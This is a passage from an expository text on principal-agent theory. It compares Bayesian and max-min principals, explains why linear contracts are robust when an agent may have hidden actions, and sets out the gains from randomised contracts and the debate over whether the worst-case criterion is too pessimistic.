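Savage restricted his theory to what he called small worlds, and Binmore reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use it elsewhere. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, Savage explained the distinction with two proverbs. In a small world a person can always look before she leaps, but in a large world there are some bridges she cannot cross until she comes to them.

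The restriction follows from Savage's view of how a person arrives at a prior. In Binmore's reading, she imagines every course that events might take and asks what she would believe after each. Her answers will probably be inconsistent at first, so she revises them until they fit together. Only then can she work back to the single prior that would produce them all. Savage did something similar when he changed his own choices between gambles after Maurice Allais showed him that they were inconsistent.

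For a principal, this would mean imagining every possible record of the agent's output and deciding what she would infer from each about his hidden actions. She would then need Bayes' rule only to avoid memorizing all her conclusions. Many modern Bayesians work in the opposite direction, starting with a prior and calculating what to believe after each record. Binmore objects that this keeps a person's beliefs consistent but does not make them accurate.

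More data may not correct a bad prior. The usual theorems that beliefs converge on the truth assume a finite list of possibilities, each with a positive probability. If a salesperson can book fake orders through a friend and the principal has never thought of this, her prior does not include it, and updating cannot add it. She has to revise the list, and Bayes' rule provides no method for doing so.

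She might respond to ignorance by giving every possibility the same probability, as the principle of insufficient reason recommends. But the best share then depends on how she describes the possibilities. If she lists "no free action" and "a free action that yields 80", then $p$ is one half and the best share is 0.04. If she lists "no free action" and nine shortcuts that each yield 80, only one of which the agent could have, then $p$ is one tenth and the best share is 0.2. The shortcuts all have the same effect on her payoff, so the share changes only because she has described the free action in more detail.

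None of this makes the max-min criterion right for large worlds. Binmore doubts that a person who fails to settle on one prior will have a well-defined set of them, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory requires. A max-min principal can also overlook possibilities, such as damage worse than the lowest output she has allowed for. However, her uncertainty set is much easier to describe, because she needs limits on output and cost but not a list of what the agent might do within them.

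Binmore still accepts Bayesian methods as a modelling tool, and he has no objection to a statistician who uses a prior because similar priors have worked well on similar problems. A principal with long experience of similar agents may have the same grounds for using a prior.

### Bayesian models that lead to linear contracts

Several models explain linear contracts without a worst-case criterion. *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) studies an agent who works over many periods and has constant absolute risk aversion, so his attitude to a given gamble does not depend on his wealth. If such an agent is a salesperson who makes at most one sale a day, his past earnings do not affect how he responds to today's incentives, so the best bonus for a sale is the same every day. His total pay is then linear in the number of sales.

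They explain the result partly by the agent's freedom to adjust as he goes along. He could use this freedom to exploit a nonlinear contract, as salespeople with a monthly target do when they delay orders.

In the continuous-time version of the model, the solution is the same as in a simple static problem where output is effort plus normally distributed noise and the contract has to be linear. If effort $e$ costs $ke^2/2$, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and $r$ measures the agent's risk aversion, the best share is

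$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+rk\sigma^2}.$$

If the agent is risk-neutral, $r=0$ and he should keep the whole output, as in the sale of the project described earlier. So the principal keeps part of the output here to shield the agent from risk, whereas in Carroll's model she does so because of limited liability.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the principal knows what the agent can do, so the model does not show that a linear contract protects her against unknown actions. They suspected that linear contracts are popular because they are robust but, as Carroll notes, doubted that they could show this "in any traditional Bayesian model".

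Diamond (1998), in *Managerial Incentives*, considers a manager who decides whether to work and then chooses among the strategies his work makes available. In the simplest case, output is 0, $x_2$ or $x_3$, and his pay is 0, $s_2$ or $s_3$ respectively. If effort were the only issue, it would usually be best to pay him only at the output that is the strongest evidence of effort. But his choice of strategy depends on the ratio $s_2/s_3$, and expected output is highest when that ratio equals $x_2/x_3$, which makes the contract linear.

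Any other ratio leads the manager to choose a worse strategy. The resulting loss grows with the size of the firm, while the savings from a better test of effort grow only with the cost of effort. The optimal contract is therefore close to linear in a firm with billions at stake and a manager whose effort costs millions.

This requires that the manager can vary the probabilities of the different outputs independently. If there are four outputs but he controls only one variable, many pay schedules lead him to choose the same strategy. The principal can then choose the cheapest schedule that induces effort, which need not be close to linear.

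In a 1995 working paper, Diamond also shows that a linear contract induces effort at least as cheaply as any other if the agent can exchange any output for a gamble with the same average and can insure himself on fair terms. This second result does not require the agent's disutility of effort to be small.

In the running example, fair gambles remove the advantage of the bonus of 4. An agent with a free output of 80 could exchange it for an 80 per cent chance of 100 and earn an expected bonus of 3.2, while the known work would leave him with nothing after his cost. To make him work, the bonus must be 20, which is also what he earns under a 20 per cent share. If the agent can always gamble the output of the free action, no contract beats the better of the two shares, and the threshold of 1/6 applies to all contracts.

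Carroll considers some of Diamond's assumptions restrictive, in particular that there are only two effort levels and that all output distributions with the same average are equally costly to the agent. In Diamond's model, many other contracts do just as well as the linear one, such as one that pays a bonus only at the highest output.

### When the prior is spread out

Alon, Dütting and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts*, give the principal a prior about the agent. She knows how much effort each action takes and how much output it produces on average, but only the probability distribution of his cost $c$ per unit of effort. They show that a linear contract can come close to the best contract if this distribution is spread out in the right way.

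For a share $\alpha$ and a fraction $q$, let $c_q$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of agents do not exceed. The *small-tail condition* requires agents with costs above $c_q/\alpha$ to account for at least a fraction $\eta$ of the *optimal welfare*, the expected surplus if every agent chose the efficient action. The linear contract then earns the principal at least

$$(1-\alpha)\,\eta\,q$$

times the optimal welfare. Since no contract can earn her more than the optimal welfare, the best contract earns at most $1/\bigl((1-\alpha)\eta q\bigr)$ times as much as the linear one.

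The bound comes from pairing high-cost agents with low-cost ones. With a share of one half, an agent whose cost is 2 makes the same choice as an agent whose cost is 4 and who keeps all of his output, and this choice is efficient for the high-cost agent. The principal keeps $1-\alpha$ of what the low-cost agents in these pairs produce. The fraction $q$ ensures that there are enough of them, and $\eta$ measures how much of the surplus comes from agents who have a low-cost counterpart.

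The guaranteed fractions are modest. If lower costs are at least as likely as higher ones and can be as low as zero, some linear contract earns at least a quarter of the optimal welfare and at least half of what the best contract earns. Alon and colleagues advise against taking such constants literally. It matters more that the fractions do not shrink as the number of possible actions grows.

A half share is exactly optimal if costs are uniformly distributed from zero up to a level at which hiring the agent is no longer worthwhile. To get high-cost agents to work harder, the principal must also pay low-cost agents more. With a uniform distribution, she accounts for this extra pay by treating every agent's costs as twice their actual level. An agent who keeps half of his output acts as if his costs had doubled, so he makes the choices she wants.

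The bound fails when nearly all the surplus comes from agents with almost the same cost. In one example with $n$ productive actions, the cost per unit of effort is known to be 1. The principal earns at most 2 with a linear contract, but nearly $n+1$ by paying only for the highest output. Linear contracts still do poorly when costs are spread evenly between 1 and 100, if the actions take so much effort that only agents with costs very close to 1 can produce any surplus. Even then, the best contract never earns the principal more than $n$ times as much as the best linear one.

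The condition therefore depends on more than how unsure the principal is, and she cannot check it without knowing the available actions. It also concerns only the cost of effort, so it does not protect her against an action she has not thought of.

### Computing a contract from a prior

*Bayesian Agency* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2021) comes closer to a prior over technologies. The agent has one of $\ell$ types, each with its own costs and output distributions, so each type is a technology in the terms used here. The principal knows the probability of each type.

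Linear contracts can do badly because different types may need different shares. Suppose the first type can produce 1/2 at a cost of 1/4, the second 1/4 at a cost of 3/16, and the third 1/8 at a cost of 7/64. They need shares of 50, 75 and 87.5 per cent to work. A nonlinear contract can pay exactly the cost of each output, but a linear contract offers every type the same share, so it must either overpay the first type or lose the third. When this pattern continues and the less productive types are suitably more common, the best contract earns at least $\ell/2$ times as much as any linear one.

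However, the better contract may be impossible to find in practice. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to design a contract whose loss grows noticeably more slowly than the number of types, so under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for all large problems. In the worst case, efficient methods cannot improve much on the factor of $\ell$ by which linear contracts may fall short. The best linear contract is easy to find because it requires choosing only one number.

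Linear contracts look better if the principal can also tolerate a small fixed loss. With outputs scaled between 0 and 1, and for any $\rho\ge 2$, some linear contract earns at least

$$\frac{\text{OPT}}{\rho}-2^{\,1-\rho/2},$$

where OPT is what the best contract earns. At $\rho=50$ the fixed loss is about six hundred-millionths, but the principal is guaranteed only a fiftieth of the optimum.

An optimal contract is easier to compute if the number of types or the number of possible outputs is fixed. According to Alon and colleagues, the same three researchers later showed that a principal who can offer a randomised menu of contracts can find the best such menu efficiently. But this efficiency is relative to the length of the list of types, and the crude prior above has $10^{218}$ technologies, too many for any computer to read through, even though it has only three outputs.

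### What a Bayesian principal has to supply

In practice, the principal does not need a probability for every technology. She only needs to know how output would respond to each contract she is considering. For linear contracts, this is a single curve. If $M(\alpha)$ is the average output she expects at a share $\alpha$, her expected payoff is

$$(1-\alpha)M(\alpha).$$

A firm with many salespeople can estimate this curve by trying different commissions. Suppose average output is 85 at a share of 0.04, 95 at 0.10 and 100 at 0.20. The firm keeps 81.6, 85.5 and 80, so the middle share is the best of the three. The firm does not need to know which hidden actions caused the differences.

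A firm needs much more information to set a bonus than to set a share. It would have to know how often agents could reach each target without doing the intended work, and it can learn little about this from records of commission contracts. A Bayesian has better evidence about how agents respond to a share, so she may have good reason to choose among linear contracts even if she believes some bonus would earn more.

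The estimates are useful only if the new agent resembles the earlier ones. For a new kind of agent, the principal needs another source for the curve, such as forecasts of capabilities if the agent is an AI system. She also has to choose her prior to fit the evidence, whereas a least favourable prior is chosen to make her best expected payoff as low as possible. If she has no evidence about whether $p$ is above or below 1/6, the Bayesian criterion gives her no reason to prefer a share of 0.04 to one of 0.2.

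## Whether the worst case amounts to a belief

Wald connected the max-min criterion to the Bayesian one by showing that, in well-behaved problems, the minimax rule is also the best rule for someone who holds a least favourable prior. A critic could then describe the cautious principal as a Bayesian with pessimistic beliefs and ask why she holds them. In Carroll's model, this description fails if she offers one fixed contract but works if she can choose her contract at random.

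### Wald's link

The policymaker with the randomised trial shows how the link works. Let $q$ be her probability that the programme is good. Her expected loss is $2q+2.2(1-q)$ if she follows the trial, $10q$ if she never adopts and $11(1-q)$ if she always adopts. A Bayesian picks the rule with the smallest expected loss. The least favourable prior, $q\approx 0.216$, makes that smallest loss as large as possible. At this prior, following the trial and never adopting both have an expected loss of about 2.16.

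Following the trial is therefore a best choice under this prior, but its largest expected loss is 2.2, not 2.16. If she instead randomises, rejecting the programme 2 per cent of the time even after a favourable verdict, her expected loss is about 2.16 whether the programme is good or bad. No rule has a smaller maximum, because every rule has an average loss of at least 2.16 under the least favourable prior.

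Game theorists call such a pair a *saddle point*, meaning that no other rule does better against the prior and no other prior is worse for the rule. The policymaker gives the good programme a probability of about a fifth, so she is not certain that the worst case will occur.

### Why a single fixed contract has no such belief

A saddle point for the 20 per cent share in the running example would require a technology under which no contract earns more than 64, the max-min value. Carroll proves in Proposition 1 that no such technology exists. Whenever the best fixed share is positive, a principal who knew the technology and chose her contract to suit it could earn at least some fixed amount above that share's guarantee, whatever the technology.

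The worst case for the 20 per cent share is a costless action with an expected output just above 80. This action hurts the principal only because she has already promised the agent 20 per cent. If she had known about it, she could have offered him a tiny share and kept nearly 80.

The general proof looks at the cost $c$ of whatever action the agent takes under the 20 per cent share. If $c$ is at least 2, half the cost of the known work, his pay must be at least 18, because he still nets at least 16. The principal keeps four times his pay, so she already gets at least 72. If $c$ is below 2, the action has an expected output of at least $80+5c$. A principal who knew of this action could choose the best share for it and guarantee herself at least

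$$\left(\sqrt{80+5c}-\sqrt{c}\right)^2.$$

This falls as $c$ rises, but only to about 65.2 at $c=2$. So for every technology, some contract earns at least 65.2.

The principal cannot capture this gain by offering a menu of contracts and letting the agent choose. An agent with free output would pick the generous contract meant for an agent without it. Carroll's Theorem 4 shows that no menu has a higher guarantee than the best single contract.

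To see why, let $w_0$ be the contract that an agent with only the known actions would pick from the menu. Suppose that under $w_0$ alone, some additional action would leave the principal with less than the menu supposedly guarantees. An agent who has that action can still pick $w_0$, so he will pick another contract only if it pays him at least as much for the action, and then the principal gets no more than under $w_0$. The menu therefore cannot guarantee more than $w_0$ does.

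### A coin toss between two shares

Carroll suspected that the gap in Proposition 1 meant the principal could gain by randomising, but left the problem open. The natural tool is John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which closes such gaps in many games by letting the players randomise. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, explains that the usual versions are hard to apply here because there is no obvious way to average two technologies and because the principal's payoff jumps when the agent switches actions. He instead constructs a better random contract by tossing a fair coin between the best fixed share and a slightly lower one.

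In the running example, the lower share can be 0.11. Offered alone, it guarantees the principal only about 56.6, because the agent might have a costless action with an expected output of just over 63.6. But a single technology has to serve for both results of the toss. If the agent has a costless action that yields just over 80, he takes it under either share, and the principal averages

$$\tfrac12(0.8\times 80)+\tfrac12(0.89\times 80)=67.6.$$

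If the agent's only costless action yields just over 63.6, he uses it under the lower share but does the known work under the higher one, and the principal averages about 68.3. No technology brings her average below 67.6. The worst-case output is still 80, as under the fixed share of 0.2, but half the time she pays less for it.

The argument also works, with some changes, when the agent is risk-averse. But it requires limited liability, because without it no random contract could guarantee more than selling the project to the agent does.

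### The best random contract

Two groups independently found the best random contract in 2024. Bo Peng and Zhihao Gavin Tang guessed its form and verified it. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Toikka and Vohra, 2024) derives it from a general argument for linear contracts. The two groups then merged their work into a paper with the same title (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025).

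The joint paper first shows that, given any random choice among finitely many contracts, the principal can replace each contract with a linear one, keep the same probabilities, and have at least as high a guarantee. This is difficult to prove because an action designed to do damage under one contract is also available to the agent under all the others. The proof solves this problem by finding an order in which Carroll's supporting-line step works on one contract at a time.

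The highest guarantee is then

$$\bar v=\max_{\alpha}\frac{V_A(\alpha\mid\mathcal{A}_0)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)},$$

where the numerator is what the agent can earn from the known actions at a share of $\alpha$. If the maximum is at a positive share $\bar\alpha$, the principal draws her share from between zero and $\bar\alpha$, and the chance that it is at most $\alpha$ is $\ln(1-\alpha)/\ln(1-\bar\alpha)$.

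In the running example, the numerator is $100\alpha-4$ for shares of at least 0.04. The maximum is at $\bar\alpha\approx 0.269$, where the guarantee is about $22.9/0.314$, or 73.1, compared with 64 for the best fixed share. The share drawn averages only 0.14 but exceeds 0.2 about 29 per cent of the time.

The formula works because the probability density of each share $\alpha$ is proportional to $1/(1-\alpha)$, and the principal keeps $1-\alpha$ of output. The two factors cancel, so her expected payoff is proportional to the area under a curve that plots expected output against the share, from zero to 0.269. A small rise in the share increases the agent's payoff by that rise times his expected output. The area is therefore his payoff at the top share. The known work would give him 22.9 at that share, so the area is at least 22.9.

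If the agent has no unknown actions, the area is exactly 22.9 and the principal again gets 73.1, whereas she would get 80 under the fixed share of 0.2. The random contract does worse because about 13 per cent of the time she draws a share below 0.04, and an agent with only the known actions then does nothing.

The relative gain from randomising grows as the known work becomes more costly. The table uses the same formulas, with the output of the known work held at 100.

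| Cost of the known work | Best fixed guarantee | Best random guarantee | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 73.1 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 8.6 | 18.7 | 2.2 |
| 90 | 0.26 | 2.05 | 7.8 |

Kambhampati and colleagues prove that the ratio has no upper limit. But it becomes very large only when the known work has little surplus, so a large ratio can correspond to a small gain in money, as in the last row, where the principal gains less than 2.

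Randomising can help the agent too. In an example from the joint paper, the agent has two known actions, one that yields 1.25 at no cost and one that yields 4 at a cost of 1. The best fixed contract pays him essentially nothing and relies on the free action. The best random contract raises the principal's guarantee from 1.25 to 1.53 and almost always gives the agent a positive share. In the running example, however, randomising lowers his expected payoff from 16 to about 10.4 if he has only the known actions.

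### The belief that matches it

The joint paper proves that 73.1 is the limit by describing a technology under which no contract can earn the principal more. In the running example, the agent can produce 73.1 on average for free. Higher averages cost him about 0.3 for 80, 1.7 for 90 and 4 for 100, the last of which matches the known work. He can reach each average with any distribution over outputs, so a bonus for a particular output does not help the principal. She keeps 73.1 under any share up to 0.269, because all the extra output from raising the share goes to the agent.

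The random contract and this technology form a saddle point, which restores Wald's link between the worst case and a belief. The principal therefore acts as if she were sure the agent had this technology. That belief is not especially pessimistic, since an agent with this technology produces at least 73.1 at any positive share.

No prior, even one over several technologies, makes the fixed contract's value of 64 the best the principal can expect. The random contract earns at least 73.1 under every technology, so its expected payoff is at least 73.1 under any prior. That payoff is an average over fixed shares, so at least one of those shares also earns 73.1 or more in expectation under the same prior.

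Her choice of contract can still be optimal under a belief. Against the technology just described, a fixed share of 0.2 earns 73.1, as much as any contract can. Someone who sees her offer 20 per cent cannot tell whether she is maximising a guarantee or believes the agent has this technology. The price at which she would give up the project could show which, since a believer would want 73.1 and a principal who values the project by the best fixed guarantee would accept 64.

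The saddle point also implies that random menus cannot beat the best random contract, which answers another question Carroll had left open. Whatever menus the principal randomises over, an agent with this technology ends up with a contract from one of them, and no contract earns the principal more than 73.1 with such an agent.

### Whether the technology can depend on the draw

All these gains require the agent's technology to stay the same whatever share the principal draws. If an opponent could choose the technology after seeing the share, each share would be worth only its own guarantee. Randomising would then yield an average of those guarantees, which cannot exceed the highest of them, 64.

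| Contract | Guarantee if the technology is fixed before the draw | Guarantee if an opponent picks it after the draw | Payoff if there are no unknown actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of 0.20 | 64 | 64 | 80 |
| Fair coin between 0.20 and 0.11 | 67.6 | 60.3 | 84.5 |
| Best random contract | 73.1 | 48.8 | 73.1 |

The best random contract therefore loses more than 15 if the principal is wrong about the order, but gains only about 9 if she is right. If she is unsure, the coin toss between two shares looks like the better choice, since it loses 3.7 or gains 3.6 and also earns more when the agent has no hidden actions.

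The dispute goes back to Howard Raiffa's response to Ellsberg in 1961. As Baillon, Halevy and Li summarise it, a person who can randomise her choice can turn uncertainty into ordinary risk. In the example with two urns, the subject can mix the two bets on urn B evenly by tossing a coin to choose the colour, so she has no reason to pay extra for urn A. But if someone fills the urn after seeing the coin, the toss gives her no protection.

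Decision theorists have axioms for both views. In *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (Saito 2015), a person has beliefs about whether her own randomising removes the effects of uncertainty, and the paper shows how her preferences can reveal them. *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang 2020) allows for cases in between. In its model, nature selects a set of priors before the person moves and a single prior from that set afterwards.

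Suppose the subject knows that urn B holds between 40 and 60 black balls. Before her toss, someone settles whether the number is in the lower half of the range (40 to 50) or the upper half (50 to 60). After the toss, an opponent picks the exact number within that half. In the lower half, a bet on black wins with probability at least 0.4 and a bet on red with probability at least 0.5, so with a \$100 prize the toss is worth \$45. The upper half gives the same value. Without the toss, a bet on either colour is worth \$40. If the exact number were settled before the toss, the toss would be worth \$50.

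For most contracts, the technology seems to be fixed before the draw. A salesperson's skills and contacts do not change because his employer's computer draws 11 per cent instead of 20. Kambhampati and colleagues make this argument about physical processes such as the choice of agent, and note that the same position is implicit in much recent work on robust mechanism design. It holds even if the salesperson looks for loopholes after he sees his contract, because any loophole he could find is already an action in his technology, with the cost of finding it included.

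The order can reverse when the draw affects who takes the job. If the employer draws the share and then advertises it, different people may apply at 11 per cent than at 20, and the worst applicant may also differ. She can avoid this by choosing the agent before she draws.

### Whether the principal should value the toss

If the technology is fixed before the contract is drawn, the case for randomising does not depend on a special attitude to ambiguity. The best random contract has an expected payoff of at least 73.1, whatever actions the agent can take. A risk-neutral principal who ranks contracts by their lowest expected payoff must therefore prefer it to a fixed share that guarantees 64. She could reject it only if she doubted that the technology is fixed first or used a different criterion.

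The harder problem is getting the principal to keep to the share she draws. Suppose she draws 0.05. By itself this share guarantees only 19, so if she applies the max-min criterion again, she will want to offer 0.2 instead. The agent would learn to expect this, and the gain from randomising would disappear.

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that the principal does not need to commit to the draw, because she is indifferent among all the shares she might draw against the worst-case technology. This holds if she takes that technology as given. If she still treats every technology as possible, she does need to commit, just as the policymaker had to stick to her plan for using the trial.

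Experiments suggest that people differ in how they treat such lotteries. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon et al., 2022) examined the common practice of paying subjects for one randomly selected decision, since the random selection could protect them against ambiguity. About half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated all their decisions as a single problem, and the other half treated each one separately.

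Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, found that subjects did not fully understand the problem they faced, and that explaining it further moved their choices towards what models of ambiguity aversion predict. This is some evidence against the view that ambiguity aversion is simply a mistake, although neither experiment shows how a principal ought to choose.

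## The charge of excessive pessimism

Critics who call the max-min criterion too pessimistic make four complaints. They say that the technology the principal fears could never exist, that a max-min principal ignores every case except the worst, and that her guarantee may vanish if she has described her uncertainty slightly wrongly. The fourth complaint, that the protection costs too much when nothing is wrong, is the hardest to answer.

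### Output that costs nothing

In the worst case for a share of 0.2, the agent can produce just over 80 without any effort. Carroll accepts that this is unrealistic, but under his Theorem 2 a linear contract is still best when the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of expected output.

Suppose the principal in the running example knows that every action costs the agent at least 2 per cent of its expected output. Under a share of $\alpha$, an action with expected output $m$ leaves him at most $(\alpha-0.02)m$, and he will reject it if this is less than the $100\alpha-4$ he gets from the known work. The principal's guarantee is therefore

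$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{100\alpha-4}{\alpha-0.02}.$$

This is highest at a share of 0.16, where it equals 72. The table gives the results for other minimum costs.

| Minimum cost as a percentage of expected output | Best share | Guarantee at the best share | Guarantee at a share of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 64 | 64 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 67.5 | 67.4 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 72 | 71.1 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 78.3 | 75.3 |
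| 4 | 0.04 | 96 | 80 |

If the true minimum is 1 or 2 per cent, a principal who allows for free output loses less than 1 by offering 0.2. Her loss is large only when the minimum is close to 4 per cent, because the agent then has no way to produce output much more cheaply than by the known work, and a low share is safe.

The cost floor may depend on more than expected output, since steady output may cost more than erratic output with the same mean. Theorem 2 covers this case too, but the best contract may then depend on the square of output as well as on output itself. Pay may also depend on anything else the principal can observe that is informative about cost, such as the number of customers a salesperson visits. The theorem therefore supports a plain commission only when the floor depends on expected output alone.

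The guarantees are the same whether the principal allows for one extra action or many. This addresses a critic who might object to the size of the uncertainty set rather than to free output.

The principal also does not have to be sure which set of known actions the agent has. If the productive action might cost him either 4 or 9, and he might have one more action in either case, a linear contract is still best. She plans for the higher cost, offers him a 0.3 share of output and is guaranteed 49.

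But the one extra action must be unrestricted. In *Contracting with Unknown Technologies*, Antić (2021) studies the case where the principal can rule out very bad distributions of output. In one example, an investor finances an entrepreneur whose project can earn 0, 1/2 or 1. If the entrepreneur exerts effort $e$ between 0 and 1, the chance of earning 1/2 is $2e/3$, the chance of earning 1 is $e^2/3$, and the effort costs him $e^2/2$. The investor requires an expected return of 1/48, and the contract should leave the entrepreneur as much as possible.

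| What the investor knows | Best contract for the entrepreneur | His effort | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole technology | She takes about 0.03 if the project earns 1/2 and nothing if it earns 1 | 0.93 | 0.145 |
| One technology, but any distribution is also possible | She takes 25 per cent of whatever it earns | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| One technology, and the chance of earning nothing is never above 5/6 | She takes 1/8 whenever it earns anything | 0.60 | 0.075 |

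When any distribution is possible, the best contract is equity, which is linear. The investor's worst case is a project that earns 1 with probability 1/12 and nothing otherwise. If she can rule this out, her chance of being paid is at least one in six, so a debt of 1/8 earns her the required 1/48. Debt lets the entrepreneur keep everything above the repayment, so he works harder than under equity. For intermediate lower bounds, Antić finds that mixtures of debt and equity can be best.

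Suppose, in the running example, the principal knows that any action other than idleness always yields at least 90. The best linear contract then gives the agent 4 per cent of output and guarantees the principal 86.4. She can raise the guarantee to about 91.4 by keeping the first 90 of output and giving the agent about 63 per cent of the rest. The case for a linear contract therefore depends on very low output being possible, but it does not require free output. A principal who can confidently rule out very low output should use that knowledge when choosing a contract.

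### The price of the guarantee

If the agent has only the two known actions, giving him a share of 0.2 earns the principal 80, while a share of 0.04 would earn her 96. She gives up 16 to raise her guarantee from 0 to 64. Whether this is a good trade depends on how likely a harmful hidden action is and how much it produces.

Suppose that with some probability the agent also has a costless action with expected output $m$. Under a share of 0.04, he takes it and leaves her $0.96m$. Under a share of 0.2, he does the known work as long as $m$ is at most 80, and she keeps 80. The higher share therefore has the higher expected payoff if the probability of the hidden action exceeds

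$$\frac{16}{96-0.96m}.$$

The table also shows how likely the hidden action must be to justify a share of 0.1, which costs her only 6 in the ordinary case.

| Expected output of the hidden action | Probability that justifies 0.10 over 0.04 | Probability that justifies 0.20 over 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 6% | 17% |
| 40 | 10% | 28% |
| 60 | 16% | 42% |
| 80 | None | 83% |

Even if the hidden action produces almost nothing, a share of 0.2 is better for the principal than a share of 0.1 only when the hidden action's probability is above one in six. If the hidden action yields 60 or less, a share of 0.1 is better at any probability, because the agent does the known work under both shares and the principal keeps 90 instead of 80. The higher share helps only against costless actions that yield between 60 and 80.

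The first increases in the agent's share give the principal much more protection, relative to their cost, than the later ones. Raising the share from 0.04 to 0.1 costs her 6 in the ordinary case and adds 54 to her guarantee. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 costs another 10 and adds only 10. The last part of that increase, from 0.14 to 0.2, costs 6 and adds about 2.6. Using a share of 0.04 as the baseline also makes the max-min criterion look better than it should, because that share leaves the agent with no reason to prefer the known work. Few principals would set pay so low, even if they ignored the worst case.

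The price also depends on how costly the known work is. If the principal knows of one productive action, with expected output $m$ and cost $c$, the max-min share gives up $\sqrt{c}\,(\sqrt{m}-\sqrt{c})$ in the ordinary case and guarantees $(\sqrt{m}-\sqrt{c})^2$. Each unit she gives up therefore buys

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{c}}-1$$

units of guarantee. With an output of 100, the figures are as follows.

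| Cost of the known work | Best payoff if there are no unknown actions | Amount given up | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 16 | 64 |
| 25 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 | 50 | 20.7 | 8.6 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.3 |

When the work costs 90, the principal gives up about half of her ordinary payoff in exchange for a guaranteed payoff close to zero. The max-min share is much easier to defend when the work costs little relative to what it produces.

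The max-min criterion is most reasonable for a principal who has little idea what a hidden action would yield and who could not recover from a very low payoff. It is harder to justify for a firm that hires hundreds of similar agents, since the firm gives up some profit in ordinary cases each time and can find out how often hidden actions occur. Such a firm might prefer a criterion that also gives some weight to ordinary cases.

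### Ignoring everything but the worst case

A max-min principal is indifferent between two contracts with the same guarantee, even if one *weakly dominates* the other, meaning that it never does worse and sometimes does better. Suppose there are three possible technologies, and contract A earns 60 under each, while contract B earns 60, 60 and 75. Both guarantee 60, so the max-min criterion gives her no reason to choose B.

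Tilman Börgers raised this objection in a 2017 comment titled *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*. He was responding to Chung and Ely, who studied a seller who does not know what the buyers in an auction believe about each other. They showed that, under certain conditions, her best guarantee comes from an auction in which honest bidding is each buyer's best strategy whatever the others do.

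Börgers objects that such an auction may be weakly dominated. For example, the seller could charge two buyers a fee to bet against each other on what a third buyer will bid. If they disagree about the third buyer, she earns the fee. Otherwise they decline and she loses nothing. Börgers argues that a mechanism should at least be undominated before anyone calls it robust.

In his survey, Carroll accepts that the simpler auction "isn't really selected as optimal" in such cases. He replies that it can still be instructive to show that a simple mechanism meets the weaker standard. This is a good reply if the aim is to explain why people use simple mechanisms, but it does not help a seller who has to choose one.

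The objection is weaker against linear contracts. When the known work can lead to any possible output, every max-min contract is linear. If the best share is also unique, no other single contract can weakly dominate the max-min contract, because a contract that did would have at least as high a guarantee and so would also be max-min. A menu of contracts might still dominate it, since a menu could match the guarantee, though not exceed it, and earn more in other cases.

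In the running example, a bonus of 20 for any output of 100 or more ties with a share of 0.2, but neither dominates the other. If the agent can also produce 200 for free, the bonus leaves the principal 180 and the share leaves her 160. If producing 200 costs him 10, he still does so under the share, and she gets 160. Under the bonus, he prefers the known work, and she gets 80.

In *Undominated Mechanisms*, Börgers, Li and Wang (2024) propose studying all the mechanisms that no other feasible mechanism dominates, instead of ranking mechanisms by their worst case. In the running example, this rules out shares above 0.68, because they leave the principal less than 64 even from an output of 200. But no share between 0.04 and 0.2 is dominated by another share, so the principal needs another criterion to choose among them.

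*Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) keeps the max-min criterion and adds rules for breaking ties. The principal has an ordered list of beliefs about the state of the world. She compares two options by their expected payoffs under the first belief and uses the second only if the options tie.

If the first belief covers only the states that are worst for the option she chooses, she is following the max-min criterion. If every state must also appear somewhere on the list, she never chooses a weakly dominated option. The strictest version, *proper robustness*, also requires that states worse for her appear earlier on the list. When she has finitely many options, proper robustness is equivalent to the *leximin* rule, which compares options by their lowest payoffs, then by their second-lowest if those tie, and so on.

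Suppose one contract earns 60, 60 and 90 in three states, and another earns 60, 70 and 70. The leximin rule selects the second because its second-lowest payoff is higher, even though its average is lower. A principal who follows this rule considers the other states too, but she is as cautious about them as about the worst one.

The effect of this extra caution varies by market. In the textbook account, a monopolist offers poor products to buyers with low valuations so that buyers with high valuations will pay more for better ones. Kambhampati finds that a properly robust monopolist offers every buyer the efficient product, because she prioritizes low-valuation buyers, from whom she earns least.

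When a firm sells a public good, the result is the opposite. If many people value the good highly, each of them knows that the firm will produce it anyway, so none will pay more than someone who values it little. The firm earns little in these cases, so it gives them priority. To make people pay more, it produces the good less often when fewer of them value it highly. In a large population, it is likely to produce the good only when nearly everyone values it highly.

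These tie-breaking rules do not apply directly to Carroll's model, because they require a finite number of states. In the running example with a share of 0.2, the principal's possible payoffs include every amount just above 64, so there is no second-lowest payoff to compare.

A principal could also respond to Börgers by adding features to her mechanism until running it reveals the true environment. Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, argue that this would go too far, because participants would have to master rules as complex as the whole range of environments, and the designer could no longer rely on them to play as the theory predicts.

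Brooks and Du also argue for studying the worst case. In the late 1970s, Roger Myerson used a university computer to solve three small auction problems. In the first two, the buyers' valuations were correlated, and the seller could earn as much as if she had known them by using strange side bets that depended on the exact correlation.

In the third problem, the buyers' valuations were independent, and their private information limited what the seller could earn. This was the hardest of the three problems for her, but it led to a theory of ordinary auctions that has proved useful well beyond independent valuations. Brooks and Du conclude that the hardest environments tend to produce simple mechanisms that keep working when circumstances change.

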